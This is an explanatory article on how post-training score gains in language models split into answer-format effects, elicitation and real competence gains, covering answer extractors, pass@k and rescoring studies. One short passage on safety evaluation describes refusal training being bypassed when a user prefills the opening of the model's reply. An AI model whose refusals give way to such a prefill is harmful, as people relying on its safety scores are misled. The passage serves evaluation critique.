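# Separating format and style effects from competence gains in the post-training of language models

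## How a post-trained model gets its score

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Post-training is all the later training, which teaches the model to answer questions, give replies that suit human readers, solve problems with checkable answers and decline dangerous requests. Scores on standard tests usually rise after post-training, sometimes by tens of points. Some of the rise is a gain in ability, but some of it comes from where the model writes its answer, how the reply opens, or how long and tidy the reply is, none of which makes the answer more correct. Separating these effects from gains in ability requires knowing how a score is produced.

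### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models handle text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, stopping at a special end token or a length limit. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

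Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has not been specifically trained to answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since quiz questions often appear in lists. Sometimes a base model gives the answer but then keeps writing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model writes "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the Gregorian calendar. A person can easily find the answer in this output, but a program that expects it in a fixed place may miss it.

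The main methods of post-training differ in what they reward. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The model learns to predict the replies in example conversations token by token, so it picks up their layout as well as their content. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores whole replies. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, and a reply can score well for anything the raters liked, including its tone and layout.

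Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a checking program. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The reply ends with `\boxed{77}`, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The program extracts the 77, compares it with the answer key and gives a reward of 1. A wrong answer gets 0. If the checker reads only the box, a correct 77 outside the box also gets 0, so training pushes the model towards using the box as well as towards finding the right sum.

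Safety training mostly uses the same methods with a different target. Raters or a reward model favour replies that decline harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline* briefly describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles once and the model rates its own outputs against them. Reinforcement learning then uses those ratings.

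### One question, from prompt to grade

One problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is to find how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. She sold 24 in May, so the total is 72. The reference solution on the Hugging Face dataset card ends with the line "#### 72". A model can work out 72 and still get no credit, and this can happen at several points.

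An evaluator usually shows a base model some solved examples first (customarily eight for GSM8K) so that it has a pattern to continue, while a post-trained model gets only the question, perhaps with a request about format. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites a survey in which a format mismatch alone could lower a model's score from 60% to near zero.

Then software wraps the question in a chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. Post-trained models have seen that frame many thousands of times, but a base model may never have seen it. For example, PyTorch's documentation recommends a different template for the Llama 3 base model because that model hasn't been trained on the extra special tokens. Two models can therefore receive the same input in a format that only one of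 them was trained on. The template can also add a formatting instruction that the evaluator didn't write. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, notes that the default system message of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, includes an instruction to put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, even when the prompt itself doesn't.

Next the model generates its reply, and the score can depend on where the reply stops. If the text reaches the length limit one line too early, the 72 never appears in its final form. Base models often have the opposite problem and continue past the answer. For example, a model might reach 72, then make up a new problem about stickers and finish that one with 15. A program that takes the last number in the text would then extract 15. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had this problem with Codex, OpenAI's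 early code-writing model. They cut its output at strings such as the start of a new function, because it would otherwise have kept writing functions.

The answer extractor is the program that finds the final answer in a model's reply. Strict scoring counts an answer only in the required format. If that format is "####" followed by a number, a reply that ends "So Natalia sold 72 clips altogether." gets no credit. Lenient scoring counts the answer wherever the model states it, though real programs only approximate this. For example, the GSM8K reward code in XTuner, an open training library, has a "strict" mode that requires the four hash marks and a "flexible" mode that takes the last number it finds. The code reads only about the last 300 characters, so it can miss an answer followed by long closing remarks. Minor formatting differences can also make an answer unreadable to a strict extractor.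 In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and found 150 replies that had the hash marks but that their strict extractor could not read because a currency sign preceded the number.

After extracting an answer, the program must still decide whether two expressions are equal. This is easy for whole numbers but harder for sets, matrices, or pairs such as "1/3" and "0.333333". Until 2025, the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used public ranking, got many of these harder cases wrong. It also required each solution to end with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), rescoring all 3,751 submitted models with a more tolerant checker, without changing the models, raised their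 scores on the hard mathematics subset by 4.66 points on average. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because these models typically boxed their answers, a format the old program could not read.

Post-training can also lower a model's score this way. In *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked the leaderboard's staff why that post-trained model scored so far below its base model on mathematics. The staff replied that the model was not ending its solutions with the expected sentence.

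Multiple-choice tests can be scored without an extractor. The evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options A, B, C and D and take the highest, without the model generating any text. Lambert's lecture describes this as the standard for evaluating pretraining, while post-trained models have mostly had to write out an answer since about 2024. A base model's score from option probabilities should therefore not be subtracted from a post-trained model's score on written answers.

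The score depends only on the final answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K, that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

### Extraction rate and accuracy

A little arithmetic separates two of the things that a score mixes together. Let q be the extraction rate, the share of a model's outputs in which the answer extractor finds an answer, and let u be the accuracy among those readable answers. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, as they normally do, then

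score = q × u

because the share of correct outputs equals the share of readable ones times the share of readable ones that are correct. Consider a made-up pair of models.

| | q | u | score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 42.0% |
| Trained model | 0.98 | 0.72 | 70.6% |

The reported gain, the trained model's score minus the base model's, is 28.6 points, and nearly all of it comes from the change in q. If only q had changed, the score would have risen by 0.38 × 0.70, or 26.6 points. If only u had changed, it would have risen by 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2 points. The remaining 0.8 points come from the two changes together.

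Real models can show the same pattern. Before RLVR, Chang and colleagues' strict extractor found an answer in 1,109 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 1,319 replies, and 1,025 of those answers were correct. After one of their training runs, it found an answer in 1,315 replies, of which 1,208 were correct. The score rose from 77.7% to 91.6%, while u, the share of extracted answers that were correct, fell from 92.4% to 91.9%.

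Chang and colleagues call the identity descriptive and not causal because the readable answers are a selected group. It therefore can't establish that only about two points of the made-up model's gain are real. In the example, nobody knows what the base model's unreadable 40% contain. They may hold ordinary answers in the wrong place, right about 70% of the time, in which case the base model's accuracy was really about 70% and training added very little. Or they may hold no answer at all, because the model drifted off the problem or ran out of room, in which case training taught it to finish its solutions, an improvement users would notice. The values of q and u are the same in both cases.

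Selection can distort u as well. Suppose the base model gives 600 readable answers out of 1,000, all on easy problems, and 420 are correct. Training makes another 380 answers readable, all on hard problems, and 190 of those are correct. u drops from 70% to about 62%, even though the model has not become worse at any problem. Someone has to check the unreadable outputs, by hand or with a second extractor, to find out what they contain.

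### Counting several attempts

Most published scores are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. Software usually draws tokens at random, with more randomness at a higher "temperature", so the measured score varies from run to run. Lambert's lecture gives standard deviations over repeated runs of 14 models, from 0.22 points on MMLU to 1.48 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A one-point difference between two models is often just random variation.

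Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled responses solves. Drawing exactly k responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked from the n are all failures. They then average over problems. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 200 attempts, its pass@1 there is 0.01 and its pass@100 is about 0.75. On the paper's programming problems Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

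Pass@k is useful here because it counts solutions that a model can produce but seldom does. If a base model matches its trained successor at a large k, training may have made good answers more frequent without making new ones possible. But random guessing among four options gives a pass@16 of 99%. The best temperature also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 at pass@1 and 0.8 at pass@100. When the task has a written answer, each of the k responses still goes through the answer extractor, so a low q lowers pass@k too.

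### The recurring benchmarks

Four tests come up again and again in this research.

- GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in grade-school arithmetic, each taking two to eight steps and ending in a whole number.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, which *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) assembled from high-school competitions.
- AIME is an American high-school mathematics contest with 15 problems to a paper, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
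- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the sciences to the humanities.

The form of the answer affects how much the extractor matters. GSM8K's whole numbers are fairly easy to find and compare, while answers in MATH can be roots, fractions or pairs of coordinates. *Skywork-Math* (2024) found that the choice among existing evaluation programs could change accuracy on MATH by up to 5%. The difficulty with AIME is instead its small number of problems, since one more correct answer on a single exam adds almost seven percentage points.

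### Why the split matters

A developer who sees a 28.6-point gain after a round of RLVR has to work out what the training changed. If the base model already had the answers but wrote them in the wrong place, a clearer prompt or a better extractor would have produced most of that gain with little effort. In that case, a rival method that adds five points through better problem solving deserves more credit than one that adds 28 by teaching the model to put its answers in the expected box. Research that ranks training methods by reported gain can get that order wrong.

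Misreading a score is more serious when it measures safety. A program or another model checks whether each reply is a refusal, and training that changes little beyond the opening words of replies can raise the refusal rate substantially. A model trained this way may stop refusing when a user supplies the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. A 99% refusal rate on ordinary prompts would be accurate but a poor guide to the model's behavior in that case.

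## What counts as format, elicitation and new competence

A score can rise after post-training for three reasons. In a format gain, the trained model gives the same answers in a form that the answer extractor can read. In an elicitation gain, it gives better answers by using abilities the base model already had. In a competence gain, it gives better answers that no reasonable prompt, opening or sampling setup would have drawn from the base model. Most gains are probably mixtures, and researchers don't agree on where elicitation ends and competence begins.

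### An example of each

Lyu gives a clear example of a format effect. A question from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RLVR, the model ends by putting the letter B in a box. An extractor that reads only the box marks the base model wrong. On 500 such questions, the measured gain is 30.6 points with that extractor but 9.8 points when the same outputs are scored with one that reads the answer in either place, so the other 20.8 points are format gain.

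Elicitation can change a model's answer without changing its weights. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, how many students attend a school if the 834 who study music make up two-thirds of it. They supplied the first tokens of the response (a prefill). When the prefill was a new line and "Answer", the model wrote 1002, which is wrong. When it was a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct answer, 1251.

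It is tempting to call this formatting too, since "Okay" contains no mathematics. But every later token depends on the opening, so a different one can change the whole calculation that follows. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a response into two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c is the opening of the response, and y is the rest. A prefill fixes c and lets the model continue as it normally would after that opening. After "Okay", 97% of 2,000 responses contained phrases about checking the work, compared with 5% after "To", as in "To find the total".

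No extractor can turn 1002 into 1251, and this suggests a practical test. Researchers can find a format gain by rescoring stored outputs, whereas an elicitation gain only appears when the model generates new ones. (An opening may also change where the model puts its answer, so the new outputs still need lenient scoring before the whole rise counts as elicitation.)

Competence is harder to illustrate because it requires showing that the base model couldn't do the task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used an artificial task with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 58213 into 82135 and then 12135. Qu trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, until it performed each operation almost perfectly, then tested it on chains of two to four operations. It failed all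 64 attempts on each of 150 problems. After fine-tuning on 300 examples of chains, it solved 75% of the problems on a single attempt.

A user could presumably have got the right strings out of the earlier model by giving it one operation at a time and copying each result into the next prompt. But the user would then be doing the part the model couldn't do, so such prompts must not count as "reasonable" under the definition. A cleverer prompt that nobody tried could still count, so any claim of a competence gain is based only on the prompts tried so far.

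### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If post-training mostly elicits what a model can already do, a small amount of it should have a large effect. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's "knowledge and capabilities" and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches it which formats to use with users. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen replies in a uniform, helpful style, and used no reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

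That is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a model to write replies people like. It is much weaker evidence about capabilities, because raters can prefer a reply for its tone or layout. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, raised this objection and ran the experiment again on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, as far as the data for each task went. Accuracy rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

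accuracy ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. On such a curve every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so 1,000 examples are not a natural stopping point.

GPT-4o labelled the errors in Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on GSM8K before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) than with formatting errors (0.93), but with so few checkpoints that difference means little.

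Their most striking comparison used two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of the GSM8K test right and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their replies to the same problems, using LIMA's own instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy 0.24% of the time. Part of the accuracy gap may itself be format gain, since only the GSM8K copy had practised ending its solutions with the four hash marks that strict extractors look for. The judge's preference is still a poor guide to which model could do the arithmetic. (On questions that require combining two facts, the judge did favour the more accurate model.)

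The hypothesis that a handful of examples is enough fails for mathematics. The claim about pretraining could still hold, because elicitation can also be gradual. More examples might make a model more often use methods it already had, and accuracy would rise in the same way. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may "learn to apply" their reasoning "effectively". Settling whether the methods were already there would require a comparison with what the base model can produce over many samples.

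It is easier to tell whether post-training has added a fact than whether it has added a skill. The same researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. One asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a harder version asks for that artist's father. The base model got 12 of the harder questions right, and 37 after fine-tuning on the events, so post-training can add knowledge. But another of their results points to elicitation. When they put the relevant event in the prompt, the base model got 49 of the easier questions right, while a copy already fine-tuned on multi-step questions from before the cutoff got 86. Both models had the fact in the prompt, so the gap can't be explained by one having learned it and the other not.

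### Measuring adaptation in bits

"Knowledge" and "capabilities" have no agreed meaning, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the two words with a length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it:

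complexity(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If the program could call a pretrained model, it might need only a few lines. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many otherwise complex tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available.

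Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short programs and measured their lengths, which gives upper bounds on the shortest length. Some contain a compressed prompt, some contain compressed training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and some contain a small set of extra weights. The measured lengths exclude the Python libraries that the programs use.

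Without adaptation, the base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and most of that program is the Python script itself. A 151-kilobyte program, nearly 300 times as long, reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. This makes the 2024 results much less of a challenge, because accuracy can keep rising with data even if the model needed very little information to achieve most of the gain.

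They also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. So post-training raised the model's best score and let it perform well with a much shorter program. Some of that improvement may come from practice, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

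When used to sort gains, the definition doesn't separate format from elicitation, because a short program can either tell a model where to write its answer or get it to show its working. Some of the jump from under 30% to 72.2% could be answers the base model was already giving. A short program can also contain something new, such as the name "Miley Cyrus", which takes up eleven bytes. Length measures how much information an adaptation adds, not whether the base model could have produced the answer without it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a length below which an adaptation counts as superficial, and they have no principled way to choose one.

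### Reweighting what the base model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from the base model's reach instead. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, built around a known formula. Much reinforcement learning rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of that trade-off is

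p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

where p₀ is the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, p₁ is the probability after training, R is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The same mathematics describes free energy in physics, hence the name of their account. Supervised fine-tuning fits the same form if a response earns more reward the more common it is among the demonstrations than in the base model's own output.

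In this formula, training only multiplies existing probabilities, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. In practice, a language model gives almost any string at least a tiny probability, so a nonzero probability can't be used to distinguish elicitation from new competence. Li and Liu instead use what they call accessible support, the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training that makes behaviours in this set more likely is elicitation, while training that adds behaviours to the set is creation, which corresponds to a competence gain.

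Li and Liu sort behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Some are common under ordinary sampling. Others lie in a "tail", meaning they are rare in a single attempt but appear among many. Some sit behind "barriers", a series of unlikely intermediate steps, and some have no support at all. Li and Liu count amplifying a tail as elicitation, even when it produces a large jump on a benchmark. Demonstrations from a stronger model can bring in behaviour the base model would never have produced, and reinforcement learning under a heavy penalty may only amplify what was there, so they also reject the common shorthand that supervised fine-tuning imitates while reinforcement learning discovers.

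### One success in 10,000 samples

Suppose a base model solves a problem on average once in 10,000 samples, and the trained model solves it every time. Is that elicitation or new competence? The base model has about a 0.6% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 samples, and it needs roughly 30,000 samples for a 95% chance.

LIMA's wording gives no answer, since it doesn't specify how often a model must succeed at something to have the capability.

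Under the task-complexity definition, whether repeated sampling counts as superficial adaptation depends on whether a program can recognise a correct solution. If the task is to factor a large number, a few lines of code can keep sampling from the model until the factors multiply to that number. This adaptation is superficial even if the program runs the model tens of thousands of times, because the definition counts program length and ignores running time. Without a checker, the method fails because the program cannot tell the correct sample from the others.

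On Li and Liu's account this is a tail, and therefore elicitation, if the budget allows tens of thousands of samples. Their formula also shows that such a solution can appear abruptly enough to look like a new ability on a benchmark. If correct responses receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, training raises a success rate of 0.01% to about 1.5% when β is 0.2, and to about 69% when β is 0.1.

But we can't distinguish a tail from a barrier by the success rate alone, because Li and Liu's distinction depends on how the model gets to the answer. A solution with four steps, each of which the model gets right one time in ten, also succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If each step could be checked, a search that kept the correct ones would need only about 40 tries at single steps.

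The formula also describes the result of ideal training, whereas real training can reward a success only after sampling one. A run that draws eight responses per visit to a problem would find this solution about once in 1,250 visits. In Qu's experiment, Gemma-3-1B, another small model that had learned the two string operations separately, also failed in all 9,600 test attempts. Reinforcement learning nevertheless raised its single-attempt success rate to 48%, while the same training did nothing for Qwen3-1.7B. Qu later found in the logs that, before this training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples each. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for learning to start.

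Qu's scheme leaves room for argument about which gains count as amplification. It measures how often the model finds complete solutions and, separately, how well it performs the component skills. If complete solutions are within reach, training amplifies them, and Qu counts even a solution found once in 100,000 attempts as amplification. If the model has the skills but complete solutions are absent or extremely rare, it has a composition problem, and solving that would be more than amplification. One success in 10,000 could fit either description. Qu's threshold depends on how many samples the training budget allows, so the same model can be classified differently under a different budget.

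The one success may also have been luck. Random guessing on AIME is right once in 1,000 attempts, so a model that is right once in 10,000 is doing worse than chance. Someone has to read the successful solution before it can count as evidence. A single success is much more convincing when it is a program that passes a demanding set of tests or a proof that a computer has checked.

The claim that "the base model could already do it" is incomplete without the number of samples drawn and the method used to pick out the right one.

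### Why recovery rates do not add up

Researchers often measure elicitation by changing how they run the base model and seeing what share of the trained model's gain they recover. This share is called the recovery rate. The recovery rates for different changes generally can't be added together.

| Setup | Score | Points recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, original prompt | 50 | – | – |
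| Base model, better prompt | 64 | 14 | 70% |
| Base model, supplied opening | 63 | 13 | 65% |
| Base model, both | 66 | 16 | 80% |
| Trained model | 70 | – | – |

The two separate rates add up to 135%, so they can't be distinct parts of one gain. The effects of the prompt and the opening overlap, perhaps because each gets the model to write out its working. If we assume for simplicity that neither change makes the model fail a problem it already solved, and that the two together solve every problem that either solves alone, then either change alone is enough for 11 problems, while 3 need the prompt and 2 need the opening.

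The credit each change gets therefore depends on which one the researchers make first. If they improve the prompt first, it recovers 14 points and the opening adds 2. If they start with the opening, it recovers 13 points and the prompt adds 3. They could average over the two orders and credit the prompt with 8.5 points and the opening with 7.5, but they would learn nothing new about the model.

A third prompt might recover the 4 points that neither change recovers, so they are not necessarily new competence. A recovery rate compares only totals, so the 16 recovered points may also come from different problems than the ones training fixed. Checking this requires per-problem results.

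Real results can be messier than the table. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues measured 46.0% for the base model Olmo-3-32B with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer. A prompt that asked for a last line beginning "Answer:" raised the score to 69.8%, while keeping the boxed prompt and supplying an opening raised it to 91.5%. The second prompt with an opening gave 85.2%, lower than the boxed prompt with an opening. They selected the opening separately for each prompt, so the last run didn't simply combine the same two changes. Even if it had, the separate gains of 23.8 and 45.5 points could not have added up, because the total would have been 115%.

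## Scoring the same outputs with a second answer extractor

The least compute-intensive way to find a format gain is to rescore both models' existing outputs, changing only the answer extractor. When Lyu applied this test to other groups' released models, generating the main set of outputs took about 30 hours of GPU time, and all later scoring ran on a laptop.

The test uses two answer extractors. Call the one behind the reported gain h. The other, w, looks for a stated answer in several places and applies the same rules to both models. Then

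reported gain = score(trained, h) − score(base, h)

gain under w = score(trained, w) − score(base, w)

format gain = reported gain − gain under w

format share = format gain / reported gain

In the ARC-Challenge example from the last section, the format share is 68% (20.8 of the 30.6 points).

Lyu calls w the fixed extractor. On a multiple-choice question it looks first for a letter in a box, then for one after "the answer is" or "Answer:", then for a line containing only a letter, and finally for a letter after "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, the answer counts as wrong. No question is skipped, because skipping hard questions would raise the extractor's accuracy.

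### A habit from mathematics on other tests

Developers often train a model on mathematics and then test it on other subjects to see whether the improvement carries over. Lyu examined such gains in models trained by RLVR directly from public base models, without supervised fine-tuning first. Four pairs of base and trained models showed a clear gain that could be broken down. The models in these pairs all had about 7 billion weights and came from the SimpleRL family of releases. They answered up to 500 questions from each of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), under two prompts, only one of which asked for a boxed answer. Four answer extractors from public code then scored the outputs.

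Each comparison covers one pair of models on one test, with one prompt and one extractor. In 46 comparisons the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read both models' outputs about equally well. Across these 46, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points and the gain under the fixed extractor averaged 4.0. The pooled format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, is 82%.

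Among the outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 27% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. Cut-off replies don't explain the difference, which is wider (35% against 82%) on questions where both models finished within the length limit. On GSM8K and MATH-500, by contrast, both kinds of model boxed nearly all their answers, and extractors that read only the box showed almost no format gain. Much of what carried over from mathematics to the other subjects was apparently the practice of boxing the answer.

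The 82% mostly reflects three of the four pairs, which account for 98.5% of the reported gain and start from only two base models, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain, not just the clearly positive ones, lowers the share to 75%. The share depends more on the choice of extractor. About 89% of the reported gain comes from two extractors that read only the last box, and the projects that wrote them don't use them on these three tests. For the extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code, which also accepts option letters in the text, the share is 56%.

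### Errors in the second extractor

The gain on the ARC-Challenge outputs depends heavily on which extractor reads them.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | the box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | the box, then option letters in the text | +1.0 |
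| simple-evals | a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

OpenAI's simple-evals extractor searches for a line that is requested in its own prompt but not in Lyu's prompts. In 14 of 25 comparisons, it scored the trained model at exactly 0%, even though the fixed extractor could find answers in that model's outputs. Across models, tests and prompts, the median difference between the largest and smallest gains on the same outputs was 15 points, or 10 without simple-evals.

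Even the 9.8-point gain probably overstates the gain in competence. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 replies and 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct answer, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. When language models read the replies to 80 of the questions, the base and trained models both scored 90%. A sample of 80 can't rule out a difference of a few points, but nearly all of the 30.6-point gain may come from format.

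The same language models also checked the whole result. Two of Anthropic's Claude models read 2,720 replies without seeing the answer key or which model had written each reply, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share is 77%. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the replies where it had found a letter. Among the replies where it had found no letter, they found a correct answer in 52% of the trained models' replies and 39% of the base models'. So the fixed extractor's misses favour the trained model on the ARC-Challenge outputs but the base models overall. The sample is too small to distinguish 77% from 82%, and no person has read the replies.

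### Cases where the format share is small

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo successor, one of the four pairs, the format share on MMLU is 88% with the prompt that asks for a box and 86% with the other prompt. The share was 31% in an earlier pilot with a different system message, where the gain was 18.0 points with the extractor that reads only the box and 12.4 points with the fixed extractor.

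The extraction rates explain most of those 12.4 points. Under the pilot's prompt, the fixed extractor found an answer in 55% of the base model's replies and 76% of the trained model's, but accuracy among readable answers was almost the same (55.8% and 56.7%). The trained model mainly stated an answer more often. The format share excludes this difference, which seems right if the base model had no answer to extract. But the pilot limited replies to 1,024 tokens, half the limit in the main study, so some replies may have been cut off before they reached an answer.

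The 82% figure also does not hold for the only larger pair with enough gain to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a model that another group trained from it with a method called DAPO. The format share for this pair was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion weights and below. One pair is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from size, the training method or the base model.

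The format share can be near zero even when the first extractor misses most answers. When the prompt had no instruction to box the answer, the extractor that reads only boxed answers could read at most 3% of the 32B base model's replies and 19% of the trained model's, yet it gave gains of 10 to 12 points. The fixed extractor could read most replies from both models and gave gains of 10 to 13 points. The gains are similar partly by coincidence. The fixed extractor's result is the better evidence, and it shows a substantial gain in correct answers.

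These comparisons do not measure how much of a published gain came from format. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 18.6 points on MMLU. In Lyu's outputs for the same model before and after training, generated with instructions to box the answer, the score changes by 31.8 points if the extractor reads only the box, 3.8 under the fixed extractor and −12.2 under Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. The published evaluation used a different prompt and random sampling, so finding the share of its 18.6-point gain that came from format would require the outputs from that evaluation. Other published results could be affected similarly, because 13 of the 17 comparable results in 18 recent releases relied on a program to extract answers from text.

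### Strict and lenient gains in mathematics

Format gains also occur on the tests closest to the training data. Chang and colleagues trained four models on GSM8K problems with RLVR, rewarding correct answers after the four hash marks. The models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results concern the RLVR stage alone. The strict extractor takes the first number after the hash marks. The lenient extractor does the same, but if it finds no number there, it takes the last number in the reply.

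| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.8 | 4.1 |

For the smallest Qwen model, about 93% of the gain measured with strict scoring disappears under lenient scoring. The remaining 4.6 points are unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 7.1, but that interval doesn't cover variation between training runs.

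Results from a second prompt support this reading. Before RLVR, rewording the request raised the same model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its lenient score stayed at about 71%. The model solved about as many problems under either wording, but it put far more of its answers after the hash marks under the new one. When Chang and colleagues ran RLVR with a reward for correct answers that didn't require the hash marks, the average strict gain over three runs fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

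The last number in a reply isn't always the model's answer, so two annotators also checked 625 replies from three experiments, recording the model's answer in each before they saw the correct one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the estimated gain in correct answers was between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear replies are counted. The strict gain exceeded this human-measured gain by at least 34 points even at the low end of the 95% interval. But the interval for the human-measured gain ran from −27 to +30 points. The human check therefore confirms that most of the strict gain did not come from better answers, but it can't establish whether the answers improved at all.

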